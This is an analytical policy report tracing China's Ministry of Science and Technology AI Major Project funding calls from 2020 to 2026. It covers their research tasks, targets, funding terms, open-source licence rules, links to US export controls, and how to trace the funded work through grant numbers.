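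Early US export controls may explain why the ministry asked for domestic chips in 2021. The United States restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or equipment. The ministry wrote its 2020 guideline between these two steps and did not ask for domestic chips. In the 2021 guideline, the first after the second step, it asked for both domestic chips and tools for designing them. The best-known controls, on advanced graphics chips, came too late to explain the change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, date them to October 2022, fifteen months after the call. The link to the Huawei restrictions is an inference from timing, since neither the 2021 guideline nor its covering notice mentions export controls or the United States.

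The closest official statement came three weeks after the call, at a press conference on 27 July. CGTN's *Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology reveals key fields for future development* (2021) reports that science minister Wang Zhigang said China was weak in materials, processes, high-end chips and industrial software, and would try to catch up through more major national projects. Chips and industrial software are two of the main additions to the 2021 call. However, the government could have wanted to fix these weaknesses whether or not another country was exploiting them.

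The ministry could also have arrived at much of its 2021 list simply by carrying out China's 14th Five-Year Plan, which came out on 12 March 2021, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Tech Related Chinese National Strategies*. The plan's entry on AI, as translated in Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*, calls for advances in basic theory, special chips, and open-source platforms "such as deep learning frameworks". But worries about foreign supply may have shaped the plan as well. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese economic strategy in this period stressed self-reliance in general.

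Chinese specialists 高, 符 and colleagues (2021) made a similar case in *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究*, urging the state to include core AI hardware and software in its top-level science planning and to build open-source platforms. Their article appeared a month before the call, in a journal issue on secure and "autonomous and controllable" AI. *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告*, an academic survey of the industry, lists a US "technology blockade" among the shocks to Chinese AI since 2017 but does not connect it to this call.

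US pressure probably explains why the ministry began to insist on domestic parts. It is a poor explanation for the ministry's interest in AI chips, which dates from at least 2018. The insistence on domestic parts came before the US controls of October 2022, and so did the next guideline, 科技部's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), which encouraged all teams to use domestic hardware and software. The link to US pressure is easier to show for later policy. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the analyst Kendra Schaefer directly attributes that plan's efforts to use computing power more efficiently to US chip controls.

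### Open source becomes a target

In 2018, the Ministry of Science and Technology only encouraged theory teams to open their code and share data. In the 2020 guideline, four of the five theory tasks have assessment targets that include releasing code, models, data or tools, and the fifth requires a shared, open knowledge base.

The three theory tasks in the 2021 call go further by requiring open-source releases with "a certain influence" in downloads, registered use and similar measures. The ministry was no longer satisfied with code that a team uploads at the end of a project and nobody uses. But it set no minimum, so reviewers have wide discretion, and downloads are easy to inflate. The calls had no rule about licences until 2022.

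The ministry required teams to release much less outside theory. The team for task 2.8 must release its tests and benchmarks, but the training chip's software only has to be better than mainstream open-source alternatives and need not be open source itself. The strictest release rules apply to the work with the least commercial value, perhaps because companies that contribute two yuan for every yuan of grant money expect to own what they build.

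### Cause, memory and complex systems

Task 1.1 is about causal reasoning. Most machine learning finds patterns in the training data, whether or not one thing causes the other. Suppose half the patients with a disease are severe cases, and doctors give a drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 50 per cent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 per cent in mild ones. Overall, though, only 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 72 per cent of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severe cases, so a model that learned only this overall pattern would recommend against a drug that works.

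A causal model asks what would happen if doctors gave everyone the drug. If severity z is the only thing that affects both treatment X and recovery Y, the answer is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

Here do(X) means that someone sets X instead of observing it. The formula weights each group by its share of all patients and gives 70 per cent recovery with the drug and 60 per cent without. It is hard to know which variables to include, so the ministry wanted methods that discover causal links from data. It also wanted counterfactual reasoning (what would have happened to this patient without the drug?) and reinforcement learning that uses causal structure. It expected the work to make models safer, more robust and easier to explain. The team had to test its methods in at least three large-scale settings.

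Task 1.2 is about continual learning. Training a network on something new changes the weights that store what it learned before, so it may lose old skills. One common remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and another mixes old examples into the new training. The ministry left the method open but required knowledge to grow stably. It wanted models that learn autonomously, learn from few or no examples, and grow in ability, along with a system for assessing that ability. The learning method must be robust and verifiable, but the task does not require rechecking that the system behaves acceptably after each round of learning.

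Task 1.3 is about complex dynamic systems, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from any single part. The ministry wanted models that combine known laws with data, adapt to unfamiliar surroundings and keep the system stable as conditions change. The team could choose its own applications, as long as there were at least two.

None of the 2021 theory topics was entirely new. Causal inference had its own task in 2018 (1.3), which emphasized common sense and logic, but was only one topic among several in 2020. Continual learning was part of the 2018 task on perception in changing surroundings. The 2021 task 1.3 is related to the 2018 work on crowds, but covers systems of any kind. The 2021 theory list is therefore closer to 2018's than to 2020's, in which two of the five tasks were on brain-inspired models. Language understanding, which had a theory task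 in 2020, was also dropped from the list, a year after OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3.

### Privacy, medicine and epidemics

The 2021 call has no successor to the 2020 task on testing and formally verifying AI systems. The closest task is 2.6, whose title uses *anquan* to mean data security. It is based on federated learning, in which each phone or hospital trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about the data, so the ministry also wanted encryption that allows calculations on encrypted values, and differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The system must resist manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, and run efficiently across a million devices.

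Some medical tasks have better tests than the 2020 tasks did. In task 3.4, doctors, patients and software agents debate a difficult case, and in a double-blind comparison the mixed team must score higher on average than a team of doctors alone. Task 3.5, on virtual child patients for training local doctors, requires a randomised controlled trial in at least 200 clinics.

All three social governance tasks responded to the Covid-19 pandemic. Task 4.1 automates the interviews that health workers use to trace infections, and maps people's contacts and movements. The ministry required privacy protection for the data but did not mention consent. Task 4.3 plans the delivery of emergency supplies. Task 4.2 is meant to give early warning of outbreaks worldwide, with a sensitivity above 98 per cent and a specificity above 70 per cent. These targets allow the system to miss up to 2 per cent of outbreaks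 and to raise false alarms in up to 30 per cent of the periods that do not precede one. If one period in a hundred precedes an outbreak, about 97 per cent of the alarms from a system that only just met both targets would be false.

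## The 2022 call and the calls since

The Ministry of Science and Technology issued its fourth call on 12 August 2022. The ministry planned to spend 472 million yuan, the smallest budget of the four calls, on five directions and 16 tasks. A note under the guideline's title limits access to registered users of the state's science management system, but Peking University's medical campus posted a copy outside that system.

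| Direction | Tasks | Projects per task | Maximum projects | Minimum matching funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | 2 | 1 to 2 (up to 8 for task 1.1) | 10 | none set |
| AI and science | 2 | 1 to 2 (up to 8 for task 2.1) | 10 | none set (2:1 for task 2.2) |
| Key common technologies | 3 | 1 to 2 (up to 8 for task 3.3) | 12 | 2:1 |
| Basic hardware and software | 3 | 1 to 2 | 6 | 2:1 |
| Applications | 6 | 1 to 2 (up to 5 for task 5.5) | 15 | 2:1 (none for task 5.6) |

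Task 1.1 was for young scientists. The ministry reserved 40 million yuan for it, with at most 5 million per project. Male project leaders could be no older than 38 and female leaders no older than 40. The task covered theory, algorithms and chips for "more general" AI (更为通用的人工智能). The return of the word "general" is notable because the ministry had removed it from two theory tasks in 2018, but "more general" may only mean systems that can handle a wider range of problems.

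The chip tasks have more believable targets than those of 2021, when the ministry asked for 1,000 TOPS per watt without specifying a precision. Task 4.1, for an analogue computing chip, requires at least 35 TOPS per watt at 8 bits and 200 at one bit. Because analogue computing is inexact, the ministry also limited the loss of neural network accuracy to 2 per cent compared with digital computing.

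### Foundation models before ChatGPT

Task 3.3 of the 2022 call was the Major Project's first on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than three months after the final guideline, so the ministry was not reacting to it. But the ministry was still late to the subject, since OpenAI had presented GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, and Huawei had trained PanGu-α, with up to 200 billion parameters, on its own chips in 2021.

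The ministry wanted teams to train models with more than 100 billion parameters. Such a model does not fit on one chip. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself and the values used to update it. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Teams split the model across chips (model parallelism), and they also run copies of it on different portions of the data (data parallelism). The ministry wanted training with both methods to be efficient on a cluster of a thousand nodes with domestic chips. If a node is a server with eight chips, as is common, the cluster would have about 8,000 chips.

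The other targets include an open-source set of training algorithms, a tool for compressing models, and internationally leading results on recognised benchmarks. Adding knowledge to a model must raise its "trustworthiness" (可信性) by 20 per cent, with a test of statistical significance. The ministry did not define trustworthiness, so a team could choose a convenient measure. The task has no targets for harmful output or misuse.

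Its funding terms differ more from earlier practice than its research content does:

- Up to eight teams could win, instead of the usual one or two.
- Each project ran for one year instead of three to five. The ministry would then select the best for further funding.
- A project could have at most two sub-projects and four institutions, and could take on only part of the research content and targets.
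- Every team had to take common tests on a platform that the ministry designated. The results would weigh heavily in the final assessment and in decisions about renewal.

The common tests address a weakness of the 2020 call, in which teams could often choose their own baseline. They also let the ministry move money quickly to the approach that worked best, which is useful because five-year plans for AI soon go out of date. But teams may concentrate on the test, especially if they know its contents in advance.

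One year was short but feasible. The usual estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, C is 1.8 × 10²³. A thousand chips as fast as NVIDIA's A100, running at 40 per cent of their peak, would need about 17 days. Slower domestic chips and failed runs would add to this, but access to a large enough cluster was probably a bigger obstacle than the deadline.

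The ministry also required technical solutions and algorithms to be open under Apache 2.0, the Chinese Mulan licence (version 2) or a more permissive licence. Such licences let anyone use and change the code, even in a closed commercial product. In 2021 the ministry had applied its strictest release rules only to theory teams, who needed no outside money. Teams for task 3.3 had to raise two yuan for every yuan granted and still release their results openly. It is unclear whether the rule covers a model's trained parameters, which are often worth more than the code.

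### AI for science

The direction on AI and science is new. Task 2.1 offered up to eight projects, with at most two in each of four groups of fields:

- earth science, including extreme weather, geological disasters and mineral deposits
- space and ocean science, including unmanned monitoring in extreme conditions
- chemistry and materials, including the design and screening of compounds
- biology and medicine, including drug design, cancer genes and the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules

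Applicants chose their own research question, method and targets, but a scientist from the relevant field had to lead the project. This rule makes it less likely that AI specialists will pick a problem because it suits their method.

Task 2.2 is for a shared computing platform on domestic chips and frameworks. It must solve standard equations of physics, such as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, at least twice as efficiently as conventional methods. The ministry left the technique open. One common approach trains a network u to satisfy the equation directly. If the equation is F[u] = 0 and g gives the known values at the boundary, training minimises

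L = Σ_i |F[u](x_i)|² + Σ_j |u(x_j) − g(x_j)|²

The first sum penalises the network for violating the equation at points inside the region, and the second penalises it for wrong values at the boundary. F contains derivatives of u, and the software has to calculate them quickly. The ministry therefore wanted the platform to support high-order derivatives, which image and language models rarely need.

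The ministry specified that the comparison with conventional methods must use equal computing power and precision, which makes this target one of the clearest in the call. But it did not say whether training time counts. If it does, a network that takes days to train and seconds to run will be much faster than conventional methods for an engineer who needs ten thousand solutions, but much slower for one who needs a single solution.

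### Research for an AI law

Task 5.6 is for legal research on trustworthy AI. It required no matching funds, which suits law faculties with no product to sell. The team has to examine whether existing laws work for AI and draw up a roadmap for new ones. It also has to make proposals on:

- data governance
- a system for auditing and assessing algorithms, based on research into their transparency, fairness, inclusiveness, controllability and accountability
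- the risks of AI products, with technical standards for sorting these risks by type and grade
- particular industries, such as self-driving cars, medicine and the courts

Risk grading would let legislators put heavier duties on a medical system than on a music recommender. The ministry required at least three types of risk but did not name any, so the team could choose whether to include loss of human control.

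Most of the task's targets are numerical. The team must analyse at least ten existing legal institutions, run at least five social experiments in governance, and produce at least 20 legislative proposals, standards and reports. None of the proposals has to become law, which the ministry could hardly have required of a research team. The task is therefore evidence that in 2022 the ministry wanted experts to prepare for AI legislation, but not that it had decided what the legislation should contain.

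The 2022 call has no technical counterpart to this task. In 2020 the ministry funded testing and formal verification of AI systems, but in 2022 safety appears on the technical side mostly as a general aim, for example in the young scientists' task.

### What changed after the May draft

The Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) had circulated a draft for comment in May 2022 with the same 16 topics as the final call but no budget or matching ratios. The foundation-model task changed most. Within about three months, the ministry added its whole competitive design, including a limit on the number of projects, a one-year term, a licence rule and common tests. It also dropped a requirement that training become at least a hundred times more efficient, which few teams could have met.

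Elsewhere the ministry often replaced vague or technical targets with more useful ones. In the draft of task 2.2, the platform only had to be "clearly" more efficient than conventional methods. The final text gives a figure for the efficiency gain and requires support for five kinds of domestic processor, but it reduces the number of users the platform must serve from a million to 100,000. In the farming task (5.4), the system must detect disaster areas at a scale of 10 kilometres instead of 100.

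Task 3.1 covers people and machines working together, for example in self-driving cars. The draft required a system to predict how a situation would develop with over 80 per cent accuracy and a person's intentions with over 70 per cent. The final text instead requires the system to help people finish their tasks at least 20 per cent more efficiently and to increase their trust in it by at least 20 per cent. Efficiency is a better measure of practical value than accuracy alone. The trust target is risky, because a driver who trusts a car more than it deserves is less likely to intervene in time.

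For the law task, the draft called for 21 documents and set the number of each type, including two draft legislative proposals. The final text only requires a combined total of at least 20, so a team could submit mostly reports. However, the ministry added a requirement that at least three universities use the team's plan for teaching AI law.

### From 2023 to the 2025 call

In March 2023 the ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation launched the AI for Science initiative. It covers areas such as drug development, gene research and breeding, according to CGTN's *Chinese ministry deploys AI to promote frontier sci-tech research*. The ministry promised new models for major scientific problems, platforms for particular fields and a national platform for public computing power. The initiative extended the new direction of the 2022 call, but it was not a Major Project call and had no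 published task list.

No guideline for 2023 or 2024 seems to be public, though the ministry may still have funded projects in those years. By late 2025 the programme had been renamed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence National Science and Technology Major Project (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项), and a project office issued its calls. The first batch for 2025 opened that November. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) gives applicants in the city from 7 to 30 November to apply. It includes only procedural rules, and without the guideline there is no sound basis for saying what topics the batch covered.

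### The 2026 call: everything for science

More is known about the first batch of 2026. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) lists a notice date of 17 June and a deadline of 16 July, and says staff can get the full guide by logging in to the state system or asking the university. South China Agricultural University posted a copy of the guide, 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*.

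It contains six tasks, all of them about AI for science, and every project runs for two years.

| Task | Maximum projects | One of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Science agents | 18 | at least 95 per cent of tasks completed successfully |
| 2.1 Data tools and datasets for ten disciplines | 10 | at least 10 per cent better model performance |
| 2.2 Data from major research facilities | 10 | 1 petabyte of new data a year per project |
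| 3.1 Storage for scientific data | 1 | a top-20 place in the IO500 ranking of storage systems |
| 3.2 Programming tools for domestic hardware | 1 | less than 5 per cent of core code rewritten for a new chip |
| 4.1 Detecting and repairing scientific hallucinations | 3 | at least 90 per cent of false citations detected |

The 2022 science teams worked separately on questions of their own choice. The 2026 projects are parts of one system, and most must deliver their results to a shared platform. One type of project builds a science agent, which is software that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and analyses results in one field, such as chemistry or high-energy physics. The shared system must be able to call on the agents automatically and combine them. The agents' targets include at least five "scientific breakthroughs", which the office does not define. If this target applies to each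 project, the 18 projects would have to produce at least 90 breakthroughs in two years.

Every task now requires outside funding of at least four times the central grant, so the central government pays at most a fifth of each project. In 2021 the ministry set a 4:1 ratio only for two farming tasks, and in 2022 the science teams under task 2.1 needed no outside money. The new terms favour large institutes and companies with local government support. The public guideline gives no total budget, so it is impossible to tell whether central spending rose or fell.

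Task 4.1 is the closest to AI safety. It calls for tools to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. The tools must check facts and citations, trace where data came from, and find explanations that sound coherent but contradict known science. They must also deal with outside tools that someone has tampered with and errors that grow as agents pass them to each other. The office calls part of this work "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), which means agreement with scientific mechanisms, not the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

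Repair must cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15 per cent. If a model hallucinates in 20 per cent of its answers, that would bring the rate down to 17 per cent if the target is relative, or to 5 per cent if it means percentage points. A rate of 17 per cent would be a weak result for a tool meant to make research reliable. The office is funding three teams under a "horse race" system (赛马制), in which they compete on the same task, much as the foundation-model teams did in 2022.

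The project's overall aims now include much wider use of AI in national defence, which the 2022 guideline did not mention. The wording closely follows the 2030 goals in the State Council's 2017 plan, so it does not show a new policy, and none of the six tasks is explicitly military.

### Separate calls for the brain

None of the six tasks in this batch concerns spiking networks or neuromorphic chips, which the ministry funded through the AI project in 2020. Neuromorphic chips now have their own national project. A December 2025 notice from NYU Shanghai lists that project's 2026 call, which covers the chips and their core software and had a deadline of 14 January. The ministry and an office set up for the project sponsor the call.

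The brain science project also has its own calls. The National Natural Science Foundation, which is responsible for the project, published the 2026 guideline notice on 6 March (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026). NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Program on “Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research”* (2026) refers to a direction numbered 32, so the call has at least 32 directions, and normally one project wins in each. Neither page includes the research topics. But because these calls exist, a lack of brain-inspired tasks in the AI project is no longer evidence of declining state interest.

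### Tracing the funded work

The grant number in a paper's acknowledgements is usually the best clue to what the Major Project funded. Numbers that begin with 2018AAA01 or 2020AAA01 generally belong to the first two calls, and those that begin with 2021ZD01 or 2022ZD01 to the next two. The digits after "ZD" distinguish these grants from those of the brain science project, which uses numbers such as 2021ZD02. A grant number links a paper to a project but does not show whether the project met its targets, and there seems to be no public record comparing the results of funded projects with the guidelines.

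The *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025) describes two brain-inspired language models, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, trained on chips from the Chinese company MetaX. The work combines spiking networks, which were in the 2020 call, with domestic training clusters, which were in the 2022 call. This overlap does not show that the Major Project paid for the work, and a grant number would be better evidence of funding than the paper's subject.

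The models do show how far such work had come by 2025. The developers converted an existing model, Qwen2.5, and trained it further on 150 to 160 billion tokens. The larger model has somewhat fewer parameters than the 100 billion the ministry set as a target in 2022. Judging by how the developers divided the work, it ran on at least 512 chips. The smaller model kept nearly 90 per cent of the original's performance on standard benchmarks, but these scores are for a version that computes with ordinary numbers instead of spikes. With an input of a million tokens, the smaller model produced its first word 26.5 times faster than Qwen2.5 in the developers' tests on NVIDIA H100 chips.
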